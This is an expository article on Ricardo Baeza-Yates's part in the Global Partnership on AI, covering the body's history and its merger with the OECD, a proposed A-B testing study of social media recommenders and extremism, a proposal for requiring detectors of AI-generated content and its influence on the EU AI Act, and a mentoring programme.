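# Ricardo Baeza-Yates and the Global Partnership on AI

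## The Global Partnership on AI and Baeza-Yates's place in it

Ricardo Baeza-Yates is a Chilean computer scientist who made his career in web search and data mining and now works largely on algorithmic bias and the social effects of AI. He received his doctorate from the University of Waterloo in Canada in 1989 and later co-wrote *Modern Information Retrieval*, a widely used textbook on search. From 2006 to 2016 he was vice president of research at Yahoo Labs, where he opened the company's Barcelona laboratory. He led teams of up to 150 people at Yahoo, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute* (2025). He then spent four years at NTENT, a search company. According to his *Brief Curriculum Vitae*, he was director of research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI from January 2021 to March 2025 and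 became a part-time professor at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, in September 2025.

Sources differ on his current post. One podcast biography describes him as running the AI institute of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain's national supercomputing facility. He took that job in May 2025 but held it for only about three months. In a statement reproduced in AIwire's *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025), the centre attributed his departure on 31 August to "unfulfilled mutual expectations". In June 2026 Digital Futures (2026), a research centre at KTH, introduced him as a guest professor at KTH and chief search scientist at You.com, a San Francisco company that specialises in search software for developers. An undated biography, TU Wien's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, agrees. But in September 2026 the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio, in an article that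 also appears as Grupo de Diarios América's *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital*, called him a full professor at the University of Chile and chief scientific officer of a different company, Theodora AI. He may have changed companies over the summer, or he may hold both jobs. The most certain of his current posts are the KTH professorship and his long-standing part-time chairs in Santiago and at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona.

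### The Partnership before the merger

The Global Partnership on AI is an intergovernmental body in which governments and outside experts work together on how people should develop and use AI. It is usually abbreviated to GPAI, but "the Partnership" is less ambiguous because EU law uses GPAI for "general-purpose AI". The European Union and fourteen countries launched it in June 2020. Five of the countries were in Europe (France, Germany, Italy, Slovenia and the United Kingdom), three in North America (Canada, Mexico and the United States) and six in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea). Chile and Spain, the countries with which Baeza-Yates has the closest ties, were not among them.

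A year before the Partnership was founded, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Partnership was meant to be their practical counterpart, a permanent institution with its own experts and projects. The OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group*, a catalogue entry for the group's documents, describes the Partnership as the first intergovernmental institution with a permanent focus on AI and puts the combined population of its founding members at 2.5 billion.

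By 2023 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had 29 members. Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), a machine-generated summary of a session at a United Nations internet forum that year, reports that Alan Paic described its structure as a ministerial council, an executive council, a steering committee and a "multi-stakeholder experts group". The experts worked in four groups, which GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* names as Responsible AI, Data Governance, Future of Work, and Innovation and Commercialization. Baeza-Yates is recorded in the Responsible AI group.

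Centres of expertise supported the groups and did much of the day-to-day work. The Responsible AI group's contact point was the centre in Montreal, known by its French initials, CEIMIA. The centre managed the group's mentoring programme, in which experts advised teams that were expanding an AI application, and hired consultants for it, including the person who wrote up the results.

The Partnership has never had the power to bind anyone. Its ministers could set a direction and its experts could publish recommendations, but no government or company had to follow either. Even the Principles underlying its work are part of an OECD Recommendation, which has political weight but no legal force. The Partnership could therefore influence law only if a legislature took up its ideas.

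### The merger with the OECD

Until 2024 the Partnership and the OECD were close but distinct. An OECD representative sat in on the Responsible AI group from its first year, but the Partnership's experts stated in their annual report that the Partnership was "a separate entity from the OECD". In July 2024 the two organisations combined their AI work under the Partnership's name, and the old website stopped receiving updates.

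The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* describes three governing bodies in the combined organisation:

- The Council sets strategic direction. Ministers from the member countries sit on it with senior people from business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community, and with the expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo.
- The Plenary meets twice a year and takes most of the decisions. It endorses policy outputs, approves the work programme and decides on new members. Observers may speak there but have no part in decisions.
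- The Steering Group prepares proposals for the Plenary and coordinates work between its meetings. It consists of representatives of interested member countries and the EU, of business and civil society, and of the three centres.

Below these sits an expert community of more than 500 specialists, again in working groups.

Before the merger, Inma Martinez both chaired the experts' group and co-chaired the Steering Committee, according to her signature in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group* (2023). In the new Steering Group, the expert community's seats belong to the centres, which looks like a step down for individual experts. But the Plenary can now endorse work on the members' behalf, which would give that work more standing with governments than the experts' earlier reports had. The group's November 2024 reports had no such endorsement. The experts planned them before the merger and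 published them after it, and each carries a disclaimer that neither the Partnership's members nor the OECD's had approved it.

Membership has grown considerably. In February 2026, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann announced at the AI summit in New Delhi that Malta and Saudi Arabia were joining, bringing the total to 46 countries plus the EU, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). Chile and Spain are both members now. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI at home and abroad, be able to nominate competent experts, and pay €20,000 a year. The existing members then decide by consensus. Joining the forum does not oblige a country to legislate.

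### The Responsible AI working group

"Responsible AI" in the group's name means that the people who design, deploy and govern an AI system answer for what it does, and the system itself does not. In *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, Baeza-Yates (2026) explains why he prefers this term to the alternatives. He rejects "ethical AI" because ethics is a human trait that nobody should attribute to a machine. He also rejects "trustworthy AI" because it shifts the burden onto users, who are expected to trust something that does not always work.

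The group uses the word "responsible" more loosely than Baeza-Yates does. The OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* describes the group's vision as AI that puts people at the centre, is fair and inclusive, and respects human rights and democracy. These are desirable qualities, but the vision doesn't specify who is accountable when AI lacks them. The OECD also still describes the merged Partnership's aim as "human-centric and trustworthy AI", and "trustworthy AI" is one of the two labels Baeza-Yates argues against. The disagreement is mostly about words, but it is a reason not to read the group's documents as statements of his position.

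In November 2020, during its first year, the group had 30 members based in 17 countries, not including Spain, according to the OECD's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2025), which reposts an account from that year. Fourteen members came from technical fields and sixteen from the social sciences, the humanities and related professions. Academics made up 63% of the group. Women made up 40%, and the group said it would work to raise that share. Seven other specialists took part as observers.

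Three years later, in its annual report of December 2023, the group counted 45 participants from 26 countries, of whom 67% came from science and 31% were women. So the group had spread to more countries, as its members had wanted, while the share of women had gone down. In heads, that is roughly 12 women in 2020 and 14 in 2023. (The comparison is a bit rough, since the 2020 figure left out the observers and the later one may not have.)

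Member governments could name experts, and people could also nominate themselves. In 2020 the founding members had designated all the experts except those recommended by UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency. However they were chosen, the experts were supposed to act independently. Their reports gave their personal opinions and did not commit governments, employers or the Partnership itself. This let the experts write things that 29 governments would never have agreed on, but it also meant that the group's recommendations did not indicate what any member government intended to do.

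The group absorbed a separate subgroup on pandemics in February 2022, and its 2024 work plan covered social media, the environment, gender equality, the transparency of public-sector algorithms, community-run digital systems and the mentoring programme. With subjects this varied, a member could easily have had no part in most of the work that appeared under the group's name.

### Baeza-Yates's record in the group

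There are few dated records of his part in it. In November 2021 he co-authored the group's report proposing a way to study how social media recommender systems affect their users. A November 2022 report lists him as an observer, and the December 2023 annual report lists him as an expert under Spain. The last list of participants before the website froze, in GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, also lists him as an expert, affiliated with Northeastern University. In November 2024, *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (Howson, 2024) thanked him as one of four experts who supported the mentoring programme "in its different phases". Its acknowledgements name the mentors separately and do not include him among them.

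Although Baeza-Yates was working for an American university when he was listed under Spain, he had been a part-time professor in Barcelona since 2004. From 2019 to 2023 he also sat on the Spanish government's AI Council, which helped draft the country's AI strategy. Spain probably put him forward, though experts could also nominate themselves.

Baeza-Yates's change from co-author to observer to expert may reflect a narrower use of "observer" rather than a demotion and then a promotion, and his work may have stayed much the same. In 2020 the group used "observer" both for outside specialists who took part without a member's nomination and for people sent by other organisations. The final list has only three observers, all from the OECD or UNESCO. He had also co-written a report a year before he was marked as an observer, so formal rank was a poor guide to who did the writing.

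That final list has 51 names: two co-chairs, eight project co-leads, 38 experts and the three observers. Baeza-Yates is among the 38 experts, as are Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University. This is decent evidence that he was a recognised member of the group and was not running one of its projects when the list was last updated. The list doesn't show who came to the meetings, who drafted which passage, or whose objection changed a recommendation. For example, Kelle Howson, a consultant under contract to the Montreal centre, led the writing of the mentoring report, drawing on work by dozens of experts and teams. An expert whom Howson thanks there might have shaped the whole programme or joined two calls. Baeza-Yates's 2021 co-authorship is stronger evidence of actual work, although his share of it is unknown.

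His own descriptions mostly agree with this account. On his website, in a biography from his Northeastern years, Baeza-Yates listed the Partnership among several bodies in which he was "actively involved as expert". The version of his short CV online in April 2026 goes further, giving his role as "Member of the OECD/Global Partnership on AI (steering committee)".

The claim rests on the CV, which doesn't make clear which body he means. "Steering Committee" was the name of the Partnership's body before July 2024, but "OECD/Global Partnership" sounds like the merged organisation, which has a Steering Group. If he means the Steering Group, he presumably holds one of the seats for countries, the EU, business, civil society or the expert centres. The business seat for 2025, for example, went to Barry O'Brien of IBM, according to the OECD's *Barry O'Brien*. The CV doesn't specify whom Baeza-Yates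 would represent or when he joined. He could also mean the steering committee of a single project, which would be a much smaller role. The biography that Digital Futures published for its June 2026 workshop describes him more loosely as a member of "technology policy committees or expert groups" at the OECD and three other organisations, which would be accurate even if he had only an ordinary seat in a working group.

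## Studying how social media recommender systems affect users

Baeza-Yates's best-documented work for the Partnership is on recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the items in a social media user's feed. In November 2021, *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), which he wrote with ten others, proposed a way to find out whether these systems lead people towards harmful content. A year later, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) described attempts by its ten authors, again including Baeza-Yates, to get a company to try the method. In May 2024 he and his co-authors asked the EU to give researchers a right to such studies in *Social Media Governance Policy Brief* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024).

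Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led the project. *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms*, the project page of the Montreal centre CEIMIA, lists Baeza-Yates on a five-person working committee under them, so he stayed with the project for at least two and a half years. The subject suits him because ranking items in a feed is similar to ranking search results. The arguments in these papers are the work of the whole group.

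### How a recommender system learns from its own choices

The worry behind the project comes from the way these systems learn. A typical system first draws up a shortlist of items that similar users have liked. It then scores each item by how likely this particular user is to engage with it, for example by clicking, sharing or commenting. Tastes change and new items arrive all the time, so the company has to keep retraining the system, and this creates a loop:

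1. The system predicts what a user will engage with and puts those items at the top of the feed.
2. The user clicks on some of them. Items that never reach the feed mostly get no clicks, however much the user might have liked them.
3. The system treats the clicks as fresh evidence of the user's tastes.
4. The next feed contains more of the same kinds of item, and the loop starts again.

Someone shown nine football videos and one cooking video will probably click on football, even if they would have chosen cooking from an equal mix. To counter this, designers mix in items whose appeal to the user is uncertain. This weakens the feedback loop, but part of every feed is still based on the system's earlier predictions.

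The loop alone would only give people more of what they already like. To explain how it could lead to extremism, Knott and colleagues draw on psychologists' findings that social media users have small biases towards certain kinds of content, such as angry moral language, attacks on political opponents and falsehoods. A small bias could add up if the system keeps learning from it, just as a slightly misaligned steering wheel will eventually take a car off the road.

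Their mathematical version uses a 2019 model by Jiang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In this model, μₜ(a) is a user's interest in item a at time t, and θₜ is the system's estimate of the user's interests. The user's interest in an item rises if they click on it, so that μₜ₊₁(a) > μₜ(a), and falls if they pass it over. The system updates θ from the same clicks. The user's drift is the distance between their present and original interests, ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. With only two items, a user whose interests go from 1 and 1 to 4 and −3 has drifted by √(3² + 4²) = 5.

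Jiang and colleagues call the user's interests "strongly degenerate" if this distance grows without limit. It grows fastest when the system predicts the user's tastes perfectly and recommends only the items they like most. In simulations, the distance grew more slowly when the system was less accurate or explored more.

This evidence is weaker than it may look. Jiang and colleagues assume a user whose interests already tend to drift and study how the recommender changes the speed of that drift, so their model can't show that real users drift. The distance in their model would also grow if someone developed a harmless obsession with gardening. Knott and colleagues claim only a "prima facie cause for concern", which seems about right.

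### Why outside studies could not settle the question

By 2021, researchers had published many studies of real platforms, but the results conflicted. Knott and colleagues attributed this partly to differences between platforms, countries and periods, and partly to the methods available to researchers outside the companies.

One method is to log what volunteers do in their browsers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used records from a paid panel and found that YouTube's recommendations could explain only a small share of far-right viewing. But the software didn't record which videos YouTube had recommended, so the researchers had to infer the system's influence. Volunteers are also unrepresentative of users as a whole. A person moving toward violent extremism is presumably less willing than most to share a browsing history, even for money.

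Studies that use public data don't need volunteers. Ledwich and Zaitsev used YouTube's own data on recommendations among 800 political channels and found that the recommendations tended to lead towards mainstream channels and away from extreme ones. However, the data covered recommendations to anonymous visitors with no viewing history, so it left out personalisation, without which there is no feedback loop to study.

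Automated accounts can build up a history of activity. Whittaker and colleagues ran such accounts on YouTube, Reddit and Gab for two weeks, with some accounts favouring far-right items. YouTube recommended more far-right content to those accounts, while Reddit and Gab did not. But a program that follows links by a fixed rule shows only where the links go, and real people might ignore them.

A more basic limitation of all three methods is that they leave the recommender system unchanged. To learn whether the system changes people, a researcher has to alter it for some users, leave it as it is for others, and compare the two groups. Researchers outside the company can instead ask people to give up a platform altogether. In one American experiment, people who left Facebook for four weeks became less politically polarised. In a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, those who left ended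 up with a lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed. These experiments test the causal effect of Facebook as a whole, including friends and news, but can't isolate the effect of its recommender.

In 2022, Knott and colleagues conceded that automated accounts can show how a user's behaviour causes recommendations to change. But outsiders can't test well how the recommendations then affect people, which is the other half of the feedback loop.

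### What an A-B test can show

Social media companies routinely run the missing experiment in the form of A/B tests. They randomly assign users to groups, give each group a different version of the system, and compare what the groups do. They usually do this for commercial reasons, such as finding the version that keeps people on the platform longest. Knott and colleagues proposed using the same tests to measure harm.

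Suppose a platform picks 200,000 users at random and splits them into two equal groups. Group A keeps the current recommender. Group B gets a version that is identical except that it gives less weight to angry comments as a sign of interest. After eight weeks the company counts how many people in each group opened "borderline" content, which its rules permit but discourage, and how many viewed terrorist material that moderators identified only later. All the figures here are invented:

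| | Group A: current version | Group B: altered version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Opened borderline content | 2,400 (2.4%) | 1,800 (1.8%) |
| Viewed terrorist content | 6 | 4 |

The difference in the first measure is 0.6 percentage points. With groups this large, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Group A is also unlikely to have contained more angry people, because random assignment spreads them evenly across both groups. The altered weighting almost certainly caused the drop. The second measure was also a third lower, but a difference between six people and four could easily be due to chance.

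The test would not show that the current version is harmful compared with having no recommender at all. It compares two versions, and there may be no neutral third option. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and others raised this as a general problem: a feed in order of date makes some sense on Twitter but none on YouTube. They also pointed out that a change which reduces one harm may increase another or remove a benefit. Knott and colleagues answered with an analogy to speed limits. There is no neutral speed limit either, but a government choosing one still needs accident figures. This is a good answer as long as people treat the results as one input among several. (Stray later became a co-author of the 2024 brief.)

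A-B tests also have a technical weakness, because users in different groups talk to each other and share posts, which blurs the difference between the groups. Statisticians have ways to reduce this effect, and Knott and colleagues consider the problem minor compared with the faults of outside studies.

### The Twitter study

The 2022 report's main example of a public A-B test is a study of Twitter by Huszár and colleagues. Twitter introduced a personalised feed in 2016 but kept it from a control group, who continued to see the newest posts first. The study used a log of the posts users saw during a period in 2020 to compare over 11 million users who didn't have the recommender and over 46 million who did.

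It measured "amplification", or how much more of a kind of post people saw with the recommender than without it. According to Knott and colleagues, the system amplified every category of political content in every country studied, and users with the recommender were often more than twice as likely to see political items. The system amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in every country except Germany. In the United States, it also amplified partisan content more than centrist content.

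In countries with enough far-left or far-right politicians to study, however, Twitter's system generally amplified them less than it amplified moderates. This does not fit easily with the idea that recommenders pull people towards ever more extreme material. Knott and colleagues reply that the system still showed people more of these politicians than they would have seen otherwise. They add that a small minority moving towards extremism would hardly affect an average over so many users.

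The second reply is fair, because an average over 46 million people could hide thousands of individual cases. But the study provides no evidence for an effect it could not have detected. Far-right politicians are also a poor stand-in for terrorist propaganda. The study does show that a recommender can have large political effects, and that a company can publish such a finding without revealing its code or anyone's personal data.

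### The proposed fact-finding study

Knott and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2021, before the Twitter results came out. In their "fact-finding study", a company and outside researchers would jointly test whether a recommender changes users' relationship to terrorist and violent extremist content. They chose this subject partly because technology companies had already agreed, under the Christchurch Call, to examine whether their algorithms spread such content. New Zealand and France launched the Call, a commitment by governments and technology companies to act against this material, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 and streamed the attack online.

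The study described in the 2022 report would have three phases. In the design phase, researchers would agree on the method with the company's engineers, review users' rights and trade secrets with its lawyers, and get its managers' approval. They would then register the hypothesis and method before seeing any results, so that the company could not pick out the flattering ones. In the implementation phase, the company would run the test with an outside researcher embedded in its engineering team. The researcher would sign a non-disclosure agreement but could vouch that the company had done what it reported. In the last phase, both sides would publish an ordinary scientific paper in a form they had agreed on in advance.

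The hardest technical problem is choosing what to measure. Knott and colleagues distinguish "endpoint" measures, which involve actual terrorist content, from "pathway" measures, which involve material that might lead there. The last row of the invented table is an endpoint measure. It is clearly relevant, but the numbers are tiny because few people look for such content and platforms delete it when they find it. Researchers can partly work around the deletions by counting searches, or by checking old logs for views of items that moderators caught later.

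Engagement with borderline content is a pathway measure, and it gives much larger numbers. Another option is to rate everything a user engages with from 0 (unrelated to terrorism) to 1 (actual terrorist content) and take the average. Differences are hard to interpret, though. If one version of the recommender averages 0.1 and another 0.2, the second doesn't necessarily produce more extremists, because most people who look at borderline material never go further.

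Knott and colleagues suggest two checks. The first adapts a method that medical researchers use to predict the course of a disease. A company would use its historical logs to estimate how strongly each pathway behaviour predicts later engagement with terrorist content. The second is to see whether the recommender moves people by similar amounts at different points on the scale. If it moves users from 0.3 to 0.4 as readily as from 0.6 to 0.7, that is some reason to expect the same near the top. This check seems much weaker than the first, since the last step into violent extremism may be quite unlike the earlier ones. The problem with the first, as they acknowledge, is that a model that predicts radicalisation could also be used to watch individuals.

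Registering the hypothesis stops a company from hiding an unwelcome result once a study has begun, but the company can still refuse to start one, so the whole design depends on its goodwill.

### From Twitter to EU law

The New Zealand government arranged a first meeting with engineers at one company in 2021. In 2022 the group met several times with Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, and Twitter informally offered to run the study with the method that Huszár and colleagues had used. But Twitter wanted to combine the study with a trial of software from OpenMined, an open-source community whose tools let outsiders query a company's data without receiving a copy, and the talks lapsed.

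The group also took its proposal to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, where a working group adopted it as one of three possible pilot studies. Members worried about users' consent, the scarcity of terrorist content, and whether software built to test product improvements could measure other things. The working group included no company engineers, so it heard every technical concern second-hand. It recommended meetings with individual companies, but by November 2022 Knott and colleagues knew of none scheduled.

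A more prominent opportunity came in September 2022 with the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a partnership of New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined to develop software that would let outside researchers study the effects of algorithms. Knott and colleagues welcomed it but warned against waiting for the software, since the Twitter study had been done without such software. Their report was going to press when news came that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, so they added a footnote saying that this made the initiative's future uncertain.

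CEIMIA later wrote that the attempt to pilot the study had "manifested some challenges", which it did not name, and that the project would turn to EU bodies. The change of owner at Twitter may well have been one of the challenges, though the earlier talks had stalled before it. In their 2024 brief, Knott and colleagues say that the initiative has worked on a privacy-protecting interface to companies' A-B testing systems. Their only cited source for this is the New Zealand government's press release from the launch, and they report no finding about users. They would surely have mentioned it if the initiative had by then answered the question about extremist content.

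The EU's Digital Services Act offered a way to study platforms without relying on their goodwill. The law, which legislators agreed in 2022, requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they create and to open internal data to vetted researchers. In 2022 Knott and colleagues thought regulators could probably use it to get data from tests a company had already run, though perhaps not to order new ones. The detailed rules on researchers' access were still under discussion in May 2024, when the brief asked for the right to reanalyse old tests and to run new ones.

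In its original 2021 proposal, the group had promised that its study would not change any user's experience, because it would only add measurements to tests that companies were already running. The brief went well beyond that, proposing that outsiders be able to start their own experiments under safeguards modelled on medical trials. A test would begin on a simulated platform, move on to company staff, and reach real users only if the earlier stages looked safe. An ethics review would come first, and users would have to give explicit consent.

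The consent requirement is hard to object to, but it has a drawback that the brief doesn't discuss. One advantage of A-B tests in the 2022 report was that they needed no volunteers, because users had agreed to experiments in the terms of service. Requiring explicit consent would make the tests depend on volunteers again. Random assignment would still allow a fair comparison among the people who agreed, but those most at risk of radicalisation might not be among them.

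The project continued through 2024, when it covered recommender systems, harmful-content classifiers and AI-generated content, according to the OECD's *Social Media Governance project* (2025). The European Commission adopted the access rules in July 2025, and they took effect at the end of October. The rules allow vetted researchers to request data such as the results of A-B tests, but don't give them the right to make a platform run a new test. In 2026, researchers therefore have a legal route to half of what the brief asked for. A version of the fact-finding study could use old logs if a platform had run a suitable test and kept the records.

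## Two attempts to change practice: detecting AI-generated content and mentoring developers

In 2023 the social media project took on a second problem. Generative AI, the software behind chatbots and image generators, had become so good that readers could no longer reliably tell whether a person or a machine had written a text. The project proposed a legal rule for the companies that make such software. In the same year the Responsible AI working group started its mentoring programme. Baeza-Yates took part in both the project and the programme.

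### A condition for releasing a model

In July of that year, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* that developers should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting a new state-of-the-art generative model's output before releasing the model. Anyone would then be able to use a free public tool to check whether the model had produced all or part of a text or image. The report's 16 authors include Baeza-Yates, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

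That October, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) revised the proposal in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Baeza-Yates is the sixth of 12 authors. The revised rule covers any generative model intended for public use, whether or not it advances the state of the art. It exempts models that a single company uses internally, as well as the many businesses that build products on someone else's model, since the original maker's detector would still work on their output.

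The group also changed its justification. In July it argued that people have a general right to know whether a human wrote what they read. In October it preferred a more practical argument, comparing detection to food labelling. It said that nobody has a universal right to know what is in their food, but that the need is sometimes strong enough to justify making the producer tell them. A teacher wants to know how much a student has learned, and a patient wants to know whether the doctor checked the advice. This seems the better argument, because it doesn't depend on everyone accepting a new right.

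Existing and proposed laws required some chatbots to identify themselves as machines, but anyone can copy a chatbot's answer and post it elsewhere without saying a machine wrote it. A law can require that person to disclose the source, as the EU's draft AI Act did for deepfakes, but readers can't count on everyone to obey. Knott and colleagues wanted readers to be able to check for themselves whether a text was AI-generated.

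### How detectors work and how they fail

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator puts into its output. In a scheme for text by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which the group cites, the software splits its vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words before choosing each word, and then favours the green ones. The previous word determines the split, so a detector that knows the method can reconstruct it. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half of a human writer's words will be green by chance. For a text of T words, of which G are green, the detector calculates

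z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds the number expected by chance. If 140 words out of 200 are green, z is about 5.7, and a human would produce such a text less than once in ten million attempts. Short texts are hard to judge because the same proportion of green words gives a lower z. If 14 words out of 20 are green, z is only 1.8, which a human would reach about 6% of the time.

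Paraphrasing software can destroy the pattern. If only a quarter of the 200 words keep their marks, the expected number of green words falls from 140 to 110 and z falls to 1.4, which is not unusual for human writing.

Knott and colleagues thought another method, searching a log of the model's output, deserved more attention. The company keeps a private log of everything its model generates, and the detector searches it for close matches, much as a plagiarism checker searches published work. Krishna and colleagues, who demonstrated the method, found that it withstood paraphrasing better than watermarks did. The method relies on search, which is Baeza-Yates's field, but the article by Knott and colleagues doesn't credit the idea to any one of them.

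Logging also has weaknesses. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the model's maker can't log the output. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the commas in an essay, the corrected essay goes into the log, and the detector may later label the whole essay as AI-generated. The log would also contain an enormous number of private conversations.

Classifiers can be trained on examples of human and machine writing to tell the two apart, without help from the generator's maker. The group's precedent for a check before release, OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2, involved such classifiers. OpenAI released the model in stages between February and November while it and outside partners studied possible misuse. Human judges were poor at recognising the model's writing. Classifiers did better, reaching about 95% accuracy on texts of around 200 words, but their accuracy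 fell as low as 74% for versions of GPT-2 adapted to a particular subject.

Knott and colleagues argue that these results implicitly supported OpenAI's decision to release the full model. This reading is somewhat generous because, as they acknowledge, OpenAI never made a reliable detector a condition of release and doubted that automatic detection would keep working as models improved.

The doubts were reasonable, since a later OpenAI classifier recognised only 26% of AI-written text in tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to ITPro's *AI detection tools risk losing the generative AI arms race*. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 students used AI to write their essays, the classifier would flag 52 of them and 72 of the other 800, so most of the flagged students would have written their own essays.

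Better classifiers have appeared since. But Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* that once a detector has found a difference between human and machine writing, a developer can train the next generator to remove it. (Baeza-Yates is one of the paper's 17 authors.) The main reason for putting the duty on the makers of generators is that studying the output alone may eventually stop working, and only the maker can add a watermark or keep a log.

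### Objections to the rule

The group concedes that people will keep finding ways to evade detection. Its proposed law would therefore require a detector that is reliable "in the current adversarial context", meaning against the evasion methods known at the time. The law would not name a technique, so companies could switch when one stopped working. This standard answers the complaint that the rule is useless unless detection is perfect. It also makes the rule hard to enforce, because a company with a poor detector could argue that nobody else's works any better.

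Open models, which anyone can download and alter, are a more serious difficulty. Knott and colleagues reply that most of them are modified versions of a few well-known core models. If the core models complied, their licences could require anyone who modified them to comply too, and developers might be able to make the code that supports detection hard to remove. A model with many users would also attract regulators' attention.

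Those measures could work for respectable companies that build on open models, but they would do little about a propaganda team running a modified model on its own machines. The authors admit that such people would ignore the law and that ordinary policing would have to deal with them. This is a big gap, because large disinformation campaigns are one of the group's main reasons for wanting detectors.

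To reduce false accusations, the group proposes that the tool return a probability with a margin of error, mark the suspicious passages in a longer text and give no answer for a very short one. Developers would have to test it on material not used to train it. The 2024 paper adds that when a student's work is flagged, the teacher might talk to the student to check that they understand it. This is sensible, but a law can't make every teacher do it. Knott and colleagues also leave the acceptable error rate to whoever interprets the law, although that rate largely determines whether the tool is safe to use.

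Having many detectors would make false accusations more common. Each company would supply a detector for its own model, so readers would need a service that ran all the popular ones. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, at least one would wrongly flag a human text 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The service could require stronger evidence before each detector flagged a text, but it would then miss more machine-written text.

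Cost seems a smaller problem. The group suggests that advertising could pay for the tools and that small companies could adapt open-source ones. Large developers also have their own reason to want good detectors, since retraining a model indiscriminately on AI-generated material can reduce its quality.

### Did the proposal influence the AI Act?

The group's claims about its influence became stronger over time. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the draft AI Act, one of which stated that generative models should be transparent about their content being machine-made. In July, Knott and colleagues wrote that this "appears to make reference" to the kind of mechanism they wanted. By October, the group was saying that Parliament had "made some reference to our proposal", and by 2024 that the proposal "was influential" in shaping new rules in the EU and the United States.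 On its website, the Partnership also describes the group's work, apparently meaning this proposal, as influential in the development of the Act and of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

Parliament's amendment is weak evidence for any of this. It was in a recital, the explanatory part of an EU law, and mentioned neither a detector nor a test before release. The July report cites the amendments, so it came out after them, although an earlier draft may have reached Brussels.

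The text that EU legislators finally agreed is much closer to the proposal. As Knott and colleagues quote it, providers must ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. It falls on the makers of the systems and doesn't prescribe a technique. The accompanying recital lists logging as one possible method, which is perhaps the best sign of the group's influence because logging had received much less attention than watermarks. (The drafters could also have found it in the work of Krishna and colleagues.)

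But the Act doesn't require a company to demonstrate a detector before release or to give the public a free one, the two most distinctive parts of the proposal. It requires reliability only "as far as this is technically feasible" and takes cost into account. Knott and colleagues argue that the Act's reference to the state of the art should include known methods of evasion. This interpretation is plausible, but it isn't explicit in the article.

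The group did have access to people who worked on the law. The October article thanks officials in the European Commission's digital department for "useful discussions". But others were asking for similar measures. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in AI development, also asked for watermarking, and a Chinese law of 2022 already required providers to mark AI-generated content. The group probably had some influence on the Act, but a statement from someone who drafted the clause would be much better evidence than the group's own account.

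There is even less evidence of what Baeza-Yates contributed to any of this. The 2024 paper names two co-authors, Bengio and Russell, as having testified on AI before the US Senate.

Article 50 of the published Act contains the marking duty, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply. The Commission's draft code of practice, published the following month, did include free detectors, but signing it is voluntary. Even on the original timetable, the duty would have applied for only four months by December 2026, too short a time to tell whether it has produced reliable detectors.

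In the 2024 paper, Knott and colleagues expect schools and employers to adopt detectors voluntarily but think social media companies have less reason to, because their business depends less on a reputation for trustworthy information. They therefore want the law to make platforms check everything users post and label what is AI-generated. Platforms would also limit the reach of users who post such material in bulk for advertising money. Even a good detector, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would mislabel 10,000 of every million human-written posts.

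### The mentoring programme

The working group's other attempt to change practice, a mentoring programme, did not depend on legislation. It was for teams that were "struggling to scale" their applications responsibly, according to CEIMIA's *Scaling responsible artificial intelligence solutions*. Scaling might mean reaching more users, entering another country or putting the system to a new use. Each of these can create problems that a small trial doesn't reveal. For example, a medical chatbot that works well in one language may give dangerous advice in another, and data that a team can lawfully collect at home may be illegal to collect abroad.

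In the first cycle, in 2023, 23 teams from 14 or 15 countries (the two official reports differ) answered a public call. The organisers chose seven, two of which withdrew. The remaining five each had three sessions with two to six experts, who helped them identify obstacles to responsible growth and recommended changes. The programme's report from that year names Baeza-Yates among the mentors, whereas in 2024 he received only general thanks for support.

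One of the five teams, from the state government of Jalisco in western Mexico, had built a model for mapping forests. The model was about 80% accurate, which was good enough to follow broad trends in forest cover, but it would have been unsafe to fine people based on the map.

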